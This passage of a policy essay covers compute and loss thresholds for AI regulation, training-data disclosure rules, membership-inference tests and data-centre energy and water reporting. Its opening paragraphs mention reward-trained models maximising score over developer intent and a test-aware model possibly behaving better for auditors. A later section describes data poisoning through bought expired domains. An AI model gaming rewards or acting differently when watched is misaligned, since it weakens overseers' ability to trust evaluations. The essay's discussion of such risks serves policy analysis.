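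Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. A company could change how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pre-training, add a second training objective, or leave the format of the test text slightly unfamiliar to the model. These changes need not harm the finished product, and they would cost the company almost nothing because customers don't pay for a low loss. The company could lower its capability score only by selling a worse model or lying about the score, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than one of these changes to the loss.

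A limit on pre-training could also push developers towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developer wants. Four Claude models that went through the same post-training process offer some support for this view. In an automated audit where lower is better, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

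This evidence is thin because it covers only four models. Fable 5.2 was also the one most aware that it might be in a test, so it may simply have behaved better for the auditors. Kaplan concedes that the result is preliminary and that models with a lower loss may be riskier in another way, since they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Part of Pachocki's case for loss still holds. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model's abilities and of whether it can evade monitoring, along with measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Combining loss with these additions seems better than relying on either alone, though the extra tests bring back the problem that models may recognise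 them.

### The Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

In a rare indication of its training compute, Anthropic also said on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases much less.

Accounts differ on who said this. Radar Digital credits Kaplan's article, but IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) and 机器之心 attribute it to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who posted it on X. Kaplan made a closely related argument the same day, which may explain the confusion. He wrote that algorithmic progress had made total training compute a much poorer guide to ability than loss, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

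The press accounts don't make clear whether the figure includes reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that it does and links to a clarification by McCandlish on X. If this second-hand report is right, Anthropic didn't get under 10^26 just by leaving out post-training.

McCandlish said only "most" and didn't specify which models fall on which side. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks that Mythos and Fable, the largest Claude models, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus used less. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic may have trained one of those Opus versions partly on the outputs of Mythos. The usual counting rules would exclude the compute used to train Mythos, so that Opus version could be below 10^26 FLOP while depending on a model above it. Nesov had previously estimated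 the initial training of Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and was now considering about a quarter of that.

Under rules that start at 10^26, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, any duty that depends on an individual model's compute would miss most of a leading developer's releases in 2026. A law that covers the whole company once it trains one large model would miss less. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that reliance on 10^26 had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point for SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. It expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it believes that it trains more efficiently. Saying so also promotes the company, but its request for a rule that covers more of its own models is at least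 some evidence that it is sincere.

### Is compute still a useful first filter?

In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the fullest case against compute thresholds, based on the uncertain link between compute and risk. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, criticized frontier laws more narrowly, for assuming that ability came from ever larger pre-training runs just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference. That criticism has held up much better than Caputo's evidence that pre-training was "hitting a wall", which looks weak given how quickly loss fell in 2026.

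Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also in 2024, gave probably the best defence of using compute in regulation. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy and argued that regulators should use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and not to decide what safety measures a model needs. False alarms are acceptable at this stage because the closer look will clear harmless models, but the filter must not miss many dangerous ones, since nobody looks at those again.

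By that standard, 10^26 FLOP is now a poor threshold, and even 10^25 can include a weaker model while missing a stronger one. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Magic's larger model used only about 1.6 × 10^24, yet it predicts text better than any open base model, including Llama. Magic's result concerns only base models, though, and a company could still need far more compute to turn one into a frontier agent.

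The simplest fix is to lower the threshold to 10^25, but it would have to be lowered again as efficiency improves. At the rates Ho and colleagues estimated, efficiency improves tenfold in a little over two years, with a range from 17 months to almost four years.

A legislature could instead index the threshold so that it falls automatically. If it fell threefold a year from 10^26, it would be about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years, low enough to include the open model Trinity Large. But errors in the assumed rate compound, and over four years the confidence interval for efficiency gains would put the threshold anywhere from about 10^23 to 10^25. Hooker suggested setting a moving threshold relative to other recent models, which requires no efficiency estimate. This would keep attention on the leading developers, but smaller developers could fall below the threshold even as their models became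 as capable as those that had worried regulators a few years earlier.

The other option is to supplement compute. Hooker proposed combining it with other measures of risk, and McCandlish wants rules to consider a model's actual abilities and how fast AI is accelerating research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes California's SB 27, a December 2026 bill that would limit the share of compute companies can use for AI research and development. Such a limit applies to a company's whole stock of chips, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making each training run smaller.

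Efficiency is a harder problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter in the thread infers that any pause would have to be shorter.

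Nesov is less pessimistic, because the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and 2026 methods are about three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. But at the 2.8-fold yearly rate, the requirement would fall to about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in four years, roughly what Magic used in its $4 million run.

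## Training data: what is recorded and what can be checked

Better data is one way developers get more capability from the same compute, but outsiders can learn even less about a model's data than about its compute. Training compute can be reported as one number, whereas a description of the data has to cover trillions of tokens from thousands or millions of sources, and different people need different parts of it.

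### What a useful record would hold

A useful record would list each source, how much of each type of data came from it, when the developer collected it and under what licence. Authors need the sources and licences to find out whether a company used their work lawfully. Collection dates matter to people who test models, because a model can't have memorised a test that appeared after its data was collected.

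The developer would also record which sources contained personal data or conversations with users, and what it filtered out. For synthetic data, it would name the model that generated the text, since a developer can otherwise use copyrighted books indirectly, by training on the output of a model that was trained on them. For reinforcement learning, it would describe the tasks and how it scored the answers, so that outsiders could see whether the tasks closely resembled a benchmark.

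### Why developers may not have one

Training software reads from a list of files, so a developer should know which files it used, but it may not know what the files contain or who owns the contents.

Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes archives of web pages. Few pages state their licence in a form that software can read, and the same article may appear on dozens of sites. A developer that removes duplicates keeps one copy, which may come from a site that had no right to publish it.

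Datasets can contain other datasets. The Pile, a popular open collection from 2020, combined 22 smaller ones, including Books3, which held about 197,000 books from a pirate site. Developers then filter the text, sometimes have a model rewrite it, and repeat the sources they prefer, so the stored files may not show how much of each source the model trained on.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their origins to measure how much information had been lost (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). Popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap* (2024), the group's later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences,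 but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that barred commercial use. A developer could therefore check every dataset's licence and still break the terms of the original sources.

### The EU's template

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

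| Subject | What the developer must give | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company, model versions, any model it builds on, EU release date | |
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data | Exact size, and the mix of sources |
| Dates and languages | Month of the latest data, general description of languages | Dates for most individual sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one | Names of the others |
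| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and of what type | Who licensed it |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known | Names of the rest |
| Web crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, period, kinds of site, top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages, and all other domains |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market | Names of unreleased models |
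| Other sources | Narrative description, for example of scanned books or human-labelled data | Details of reinforcement learning tasks |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Trade secrets about filtering |

The size bands are extremely wide. For text they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so two models in the middle band could differ 10,000-fold in token count. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the bands often group very different models, and found, for example, that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, was in the same top band as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The bands also can't be used to estimate training compute, which requires a token count.

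A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. At most 33 datasets can pass that test, and a developer that drew equally on 50 would have to name none of them. (The Commission does forbid splitting a dataset to get under the limit.)

Common Crawl creates a bigger gap. The duty to list domains covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer can take most of its web text from there and name only Common Crawl, without listing the domains.

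The summary for a new model is due by the day the model is released in the EU. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and can declare gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who train a model further on data that changes the summary's content must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can check that a developer filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book or article was in the training data.

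### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, it covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, and those released before the law took effect got no extra time to comply. Its definition of training includes testing and validation, which the EU's summary doesn't cover.

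Developers have to post a "high-level summary" with 12 kinds of information. Mondaq's *California bill will require disclosures about data used in training AI models* lists some of them, including the number of data points, the sources and owners of the data, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The National Law Review adds whether the developer bought or licensed the data, how it cleaned the data and whether it used synthetic data. California asks about copyright and privacy more directly than the EU does, but it doesn't specifically require a list of domains or the names of the models that generated the synthetic data.

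The law also sets no standard form for disclosures and states no penalty. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that it is unclear which agency would enforce the law, or whether a description such as "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises the choice of what developers must disclose. They must give the date they first used a dataset, but needn't say whether it contained benchmark questions or information about biological weapons.

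### What developers have published

In the first year of the EU duty to publish a summary of training content, most large developers did not publish one. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from other developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

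The researchers broke the template into 242 questions and scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, giving the important questions more weight. Apertus, the Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

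This changed quickly as enforcement approached. OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, three days before the AI Office's powers began. Google also completed its form for Gemini 3 Pro in July, about eight months after releasing the model. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had counted 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still missing one.

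Some of those 46 are disputable. The lab lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names it as part of the Gemini 3 Pro family. The dispute is whether one document can cover a whole model family.

The content of the summaries is a bigger problem. Of the 64 the lab had graded, none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta got better than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. The highest grades went to small or publicly funded projects such as Pleias, Apertus and Luciole. In August, the lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl didn't state the version, which is needed to look up the pages it contained.

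OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a completed form can still disclose very little. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl. It lists categories, such as "legal and government resources", instead of the top domains. The template allows only yes or no for licensed data, but OpenAI added and ticked a third box, "Other". The crawling period begins in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so some of the data presumably came from somebody else's archive.

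Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is similar. It lists types of site and notes that they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. For synthetic data, OpenAI names GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, while Anthropic lists only kinds of model, such as "large language models". The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) assessment scores this summary at 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness.

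Even the yes-or-no answers are hard to compare. When asked whether they trained on users' interactions with the model, Anthropic answered yes and OpenAI answered no. OpenAI then answered yes for interactions with its "other services", naming ChatGPT and Codex. Both companies train on some users' chats, depending on the users' settings. OpenAI seems to have read "the model" as meaning only GPT-6 Astra, which nobody outside the company had yet used.

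The grades should be read with some caution because the researchers counted optional fields as mandatory, which lowers the scores of developers that did only what the law requires. They also graded documents, not datasets, so a well-written false summary could get an A. Bria, an image company that said it used only licensed data, scored well partly because the template requires so little information about licences. However, the template does explicitly require the missing domain lists, so faulting developers for leaving them out was not too strict.

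The Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the copyright questions cover the training summaries.

### Searching the data

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, and its OLMoTrace tool finds exact matches for a model's answer in trillions of tokens of training text within seconds.

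Outsiders can also search an open dataset for problems its creators missed, which they cannot do with a private one. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of nearly 6 billion images used to train image generators, and found 3,226 suspected cases of child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and later released a cleaned version.

Developers filter the public datasets they download, so finding an item in one doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it. For closed models, a search can only identify items that the model may have trained on.

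### Testing the model instead

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text. Models usually predict text they have trained on a little better, so a low loss suggests that the text was in the data. But models also predict clichés and legal boilerplate well in documents they haven't trained on. More careful tests therefore compare the loss with another model's loss on the same text, or look only at the words to which the model gave the lowest probability.

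Researchers score membership inference tests by how often they rank a random training text above a random unused one. Random guessing would score 50%. Michael Duan and colleagues tried five tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters whose training data were public, and most results were below 60% (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). If the values a test assigns to used and unused texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test that scores 60% and wrongly flags 5% of unused texts would correctly flag only about 10% of used ones.

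Suppose a publisher ran that test on 10,000 articles, 1,000 of which a developer had used for training. The test would flag about 100 of the used articles and 450 of the others, so more than four in five flagged articles would be false positives.

Tests of whether a document was used in training do badly on large models because a typical document passes through training only once or a few times, among trillions of tokens, and leaves little trace. It is also unclear what counts as "used", since an article may be absent from the data even though a dozen sites that quoted it are included.

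Some earlier tests reported much better results, but many of them compared old training texts with newer texts that had not been used in training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple methods, such as looking for dates, could beat the published tests on such data without consulting the model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets* (Hayes and colleagues, 2025) tried a much stronger test, which requires training many comparison models. That test still scored below 70% in realistic conditions, and many of its verdicts on individual texts were no more stable than a coin flip.

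Two other approaches are more promising. A publisher can pool weak evidence from thousands of articles, provided it has similar unpublished articles for comparison. Authors can also plant random sentences in their work and later check whether the model assigns them a higher probability than random sentences they never published, which gives a known false-alarm rate. But in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues (2024) had to repeat long sequences 1,000 times to detect them with an AUC of 0.75 (chance is 0.5) in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A developer that removes duplicates might also delete the planted text.

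The most convincing evidence that a text was in the training data is that the model can recite it. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. It had memorised far less of most other books. Recitation shows that the words were in the data, but not whether they came from a pirated copy or from fans quoting them. A model's failure to recite a book shows almost nothing about whether the book was in the data.

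All these tests work best when the tester can see the probability the model gives each token, which companies often withhold for commercial models. A developer that cooperated could prove much more about what it trained on.

### What lawsuits have revealed

Courts can force companies to hand over internal records, and copyright cases have revealed facts that no public summary contains. In a lawsuit brought by authors against Meta, the plaintiffs' lawyers reported in early 2025 that the company had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries through the site Anna's Archive. Unsealed messages showed employees worrying about the downloads.

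In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found in a similar case against Anthropic that the company had downloaded more than 7 million pirated books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In its EU summary for Opus 5, Anthropic says only that some of the data "comes from acquired physical texts".

Discovery has serious limits. Companies often hand over data under confidentiality orders, and a settlement can end discovery before much becomes public. The records may also be gone. OpenAI told a court that in 2022 it had deleted two book datasets used for GPT-3, and in *The New York Times*' case its engineers accidentally erased some results of the newspaper's searches through training data. The evidence tends to concern older models. Proof that a company downloaded a book also doesn't show that it trained on it. Alsup found that Anthropic kept some pirated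 books in its library without using them for training. Even so, discovery provides much better evidence than a summary, because opposing lawyers can examine the files and question the people who handled them.

### Secrecy and security

Developers' main objection to disclosure is that their choice of data is a trade secret. When xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, it argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It later told the court that good data take a lot of time and money to find, and that the law forced it to share them without compensation. The judge found the claim too abstract and refused to suspend the law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes that xAI appealed.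 OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries under the law (Hattingh, 2026).

Rights holders reply that they can't enforce a right unless they know somebody has used their work. CSPLA (2024), a French advisory council on copyright, complains that data are the only input to AI whose commercial value people dispute. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that researchers and others need to know the overall composition of the data and the processing steps as well as the sources. Its later article, *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, criticizes the Commission for settling for broad ranges. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), a Tech Policy Press article by the researchers who graded the summaries, argues that well-funded companies, too, should be able to manage the burden of filling in the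 form.

The security objection to publishing a list of sources is that it would help attackers plant harmful text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a large image dataset for $60 by buying expired domains that it linked to. This is a good reason not to publish exact links before training, but a weaker reason to hide the names of large sites afterwards, since attackers can already guess that developers use them.

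Trade secrecy also seems to justify withholding the proportions of different sources and the filtering methods much more than the names of the sites crawled. The proportions and methods are expensive to discover and easy for a competitor to copy. The names are less of a secret, because crawlers such as GPTBot identify themselves and a site's owner can find them in its server logs.

A developer could tell website owners, on request, whether their pages were in the training data and still protect most of its secrets. The Commission recommends that developers do this for domains outside the published list, but does not require it. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, describe the overall result as transparency in aggregate, not in detail. Requiring developers to answer would help individual authors more than narrower size ranges would,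 but someone would still have to check the answers.

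## Electricity, water and emissions

Electricity use should be easier to check than training data, because data centres buy metered power and the utility keeps its own record of the readings. But a meter usually covers a whole building, and people often want the figure for one model. Estimating a model's share requires many assumptions, several of which can change the estimate by about a fifth.

### From the chip to the meter

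The usual estimate is:

electricity = chips × hours × average power per chip × server overhead × PUE

Server overhead is the power a whole server draws divided by the power its AI chips draw. It is greater than 1 because a server also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a whole data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20% to the computing equipment's electricity use.

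Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, and an H100 draws up to 700 watts:

30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 gigawatt-hours

This figure covers only the chips. NVIDIA rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips account for 5.6. The rating seems conservative, because when Imran Latif and colleagues metered one of these servers in 2024, it never drew more than about 8.4 kilowatts, even with the chips near full load. Dividing 8.4 by 5.6 gives a server overhead of 1.5. Meta reports an average PUE of about 1.08 for its data centres. Applying both factors brings the total to 35 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 3,300 American homes use in a year. Spread over 78 days, that is an average load of about 19 megawatts.

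| Assumption changed | Electricity for the run |
|---|---|
| None (700 watts, server overhead 1.5, PUE 1.08) | 35.0 GWh |
| Chips average 560 watts | 28.0 GWh |
| Servers draw their full rated power (overhead 1.82) | 42.5 GWh |
| PUE is 1.28 | 41.4 GWh |
| Full rated power and a PUE of 1.28 | 50.3 GWh |

The 560 watts comes from the Swiss Apertus team's assumption for its own chips. The PUE of 1.28 comes from the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). The average site in that assessment used 19.8 gigawatt-hours, including 15.5 for computing equipment.

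In this example, server overhead adds 50%, while the cooling and other building loads measured by Meta's PUE add 8%, even though PUE gets most of the attention. Even the highest estimate leaves out separate storage systems and the switches that connect the servers.

Multiplying the 700 watts by utilisation would understate power use. Meta's chips ran at about 40% of their peak speed, but a chip still draws a lot of power while waiting for data.

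### Emissions and water

Analysts estimate emissions by multiplying the electricity used by the carbon intensity of the grid, which is the greenhouse gases released per kilowatt-hour. Meta's model card gives 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for the 405B model. If Meta counted only the chips' 21.6 gigawatt-hours, the implied intensity is about 414 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that intensity, the fuller estimate of 35 gigawatt-hours comes to about 14,500 tonnes. On a grid that runs mostly on nuclear or hydroelectric power, at perhaps 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same 35 gigawatt-hours would produce 1,750 tonnes.

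Water has two parts:

water = on-site cooling water + (electricity × water used per kilowatt-hour generated)

Operators measure on-site water use by water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water a site takes in per kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. Meta has reported a WUE of around 0.18, which would put the Llama run at about 6 million litres. Estimates of the water power plants use to generate the average American kilowatt-hour range from about 3 to 4.5 litres, depending partly on how researchers treat evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. That adds 105 to 157 million litres, so a company that reports only cooling water could leave out about 95% of the total.

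Improving one of the two efficiency ratios can also worsen the other. Removing heat by evaporating water takes little electricity, so a site can lower its PUE by using more water. Neither ratio accounts for where the water comes from, although a litre matters much more in a dry region.

### Why figures for the same model disagree

Analysts who agree on all the arithmetic above can still publish very different footprints for the same model, because they include different things in the footprint.

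The emissions estimate for BLOOM, an open language model that researchers trained in France in 2022, depends heavily on what is counted. Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and colleagues calculated that the electricity used directly for training caused 24.7 tonnes of emissions. Adding the power that the computers drew while idle brought the total to about 39 tonnes, and adding a share of the emissions from manufacturing the computers brought it to 50.5. Manufacturing counts for relatively more in France because the electricity there is clean.

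Experiments can matter even more. Olmo 3's chip-hours are 5.6 times higher when development work is counted along with the final runs. If Meta had the same ratio, Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 196 gigawatt-hours of electricity instead of 35. Meta hasn't published its ratio, but it is probably lower, since few companies can afford to spend several times the cost of such a large run on experiments.

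The choice of accounting method can reduce a model's reported emissions to zero. Meta's figure of 8,930 tonnes is location-based, meaning it uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The same model card gives market-based emissions of zero, because Meta buys enough renewable energy to match its electricity use over the year. Annual matching lets a company count solar power generated in June against gas-fired electricity its chips use on a January night. Hourly accounting counts only clean power generated at the same time and on the same grid as the electricity use. Google matched 100% of its 2024 electricity use under the annual method and 66% under the hourly one.

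European data centres rely heavily on annual matching too. Operators reporting to the EU said that renewables covered about 85% of the average site's electricity. Guarantees of origin, which are tradable certificates, accounted for roughly three-quarters of that share, while on-site generation supplied about 0.2% of the site's total electricity.

For questions about the grid or the climate, it seems better to publish the location-based emissions figure first, because it reflects what the extra demand does where the data centre is. Readers can then subtract the company's energy purchases, but they can't work out the location-based figure from a market-based figure of zero.

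### Google's and Mistral's studies

In 2025, Google and the French developer Mistral published the most detailed environmental footprint studies by commercial developers up to then. Neither study gives the amount of electricity used to train a model.

Google measured the electricity used by the median text prompt in its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours. That figure includes the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and the building's overhead. Counting only the active chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Mistral commissioned a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model that covers hardware manufacture, training and 18 months of use.

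| | Google | Mistral | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Median text prompt | Whole model to January 2025, and one 400-token reply | Training |
| Training | Left out | Included, but combined with use | Included |
| Electricity | 0.24 watt-hours | Not published | 1.1 GWh |
| Emissions | 0.03 grams, market-based | 20,400 tonnes; 1.14 grams per reply | – |
| Water | 0.26 millilitres, cooling only | 281 million litres; 45 millilitres per reply | – |

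A Mistral reply appears to cause 38 times the emissions of a Google prompt and use 173 times the water. Some of the difference comes from what each company counts. Including the water used at power plants would raise Google's figure to between 1.0 and 1.3 millilitres. Calculating Google's emissions from a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, instead of using market-based accounting, would raise them to about 0.1 grams. Mistral's emissions would still be about 11 times Google's, and its water use at least 35 times.

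The rest may reflect real differences in the work. Mistral Large 2 is a dense model with 123 billion parameters, and a 400-token reply is about a page of text. Google didn't say how long its median reply was or which models produced it, so ranking the two companies would be meaningless. The figures also go out of date quickly. Google said the energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

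Newer disclosures cover training better, but they come from public or non-profit projects such as Apertus and Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 study also counts development work, which Google and Apertus leave out. No leading commercial developer has published a disclosure as complete as the Olmo 3 study.

### What European data centres report

Governments have instead asked the operators of buildings for data, and the EU's scheme is the most developed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each May on their total energy use, the computing equipment's share, water, waste heat and renewable energy for the previous calendar year. Operators must meter total energy where the supply enters the site, and the computing equipment's energy at the backup power units that feed it. They must also keep records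 of their meters and measurement points for ten years, which would be useful to an inspector.

In the first round of reporting, 770 data centres reported, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. The true response rate could be higher or lower, because at least 101 of those that reported were below the 500-kilowatt threshold and nobody knows how many of the 2,199 were. Six countries supplied no usable data (Estonia sent ranges, which the analysts couldn't use). In Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, 18 of about 123 reported. Multiplying the average site's electricity use by 770 gives 15 terawatt-hours. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had estimated 45 to 65 terawatt-hours for all EU data centres in 2022.

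The consultants who analysed the returns judged the data from 76.8% of the data centres reliable. They used plausibility checks, such as whether a site's computing equipment used more energy than the whole site, and did not read any meters. Some of the published averages still look odd. The average site had 17,075 kilowatts of equipment, which used 15.5 gigawatt-hours, equivalent to only about 900 hours at full power in a year of 8,760 hours. The medians imply about 4,200 hours, which is much more plausible. Some operators probably entered their capacity in the wrong unit.

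The scheme works worst where a data centre's operator doesn't own the servers. More than half of the reporting sites were colocation centres, which rent space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Their operators must collect data on those servers from the customers, a requirement that the Uptime Institute (2025), an industry body, calls "unworkable". The measure of server capacity, one of the few fields that might have helped outsiders identify sites doing AI work, also failed to describe GPU servers properly.

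Even the good data are mostly secret, because the regulation makes every figure for an individual data centre confidential. The European Commission publishes only national and EU totals, on a dashboard. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed the confidentiality article and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told them that the article could breach EU transparency rules. An EU official replied that confidentiality had always been part of the plan, and sources close to the Commission said it feared that operators would stop reporting if it published their figures. That argument isn't very persuasive, since only about a third report even with a promise of secrecy. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause (Joyner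 and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

A draft regulation from July 2026 would make slightly more of the data public. Each data centre would get a public label with grades from A to G for PUE and WUE, and the first labels would appear by 15 August 2027. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) notes that the Commission would only consider auditing the reported data in a later review. The grades are also based on ratios, so a site could triple its electricity use and keep its A. A data centre whose chips do no useful work can still have an excellent PUE, because the ratio doesn't measure what the computers do with their electricity.

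### The American survey

The United States has no equivalent database. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or about 4.4% of the country's electricity. This is the usual national figure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) repeats it.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) wants to replace such estimates with measurements. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. On 27 November it published a Federal Register notice proposing a yearly national survey, Form EIA-872, for data centres designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The EIA expects about 1,400 respondents and plans to start the survey in 2027. Comments on the proposal close on 26 January.

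The EIA's notice leaves it unclear whether companies would have to answer the survey, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The EIA had earlier written to Senator Elizabeth Warren that it planned a mandatory survey after the pilots. Whether the survey is mandatory matters, given that about two-thirds of European data centres don't appear even in a database that the law requires them to use. The EIA would publish only aggregate results, which should help grid planners but won't let a researcher look up the site where a company trains its models.

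### Emissions reports from AI companies

Large cloud companies publish their total emissions, but the biggest specialist AI developers had published nothing comparable by August 2026. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street*, reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no greenhouse gas emissions, set no net-zero targets and issued no sustainability reports, though both were preparing to go public. Investors who once pressed companies for these figures had mostly stopped doing so.

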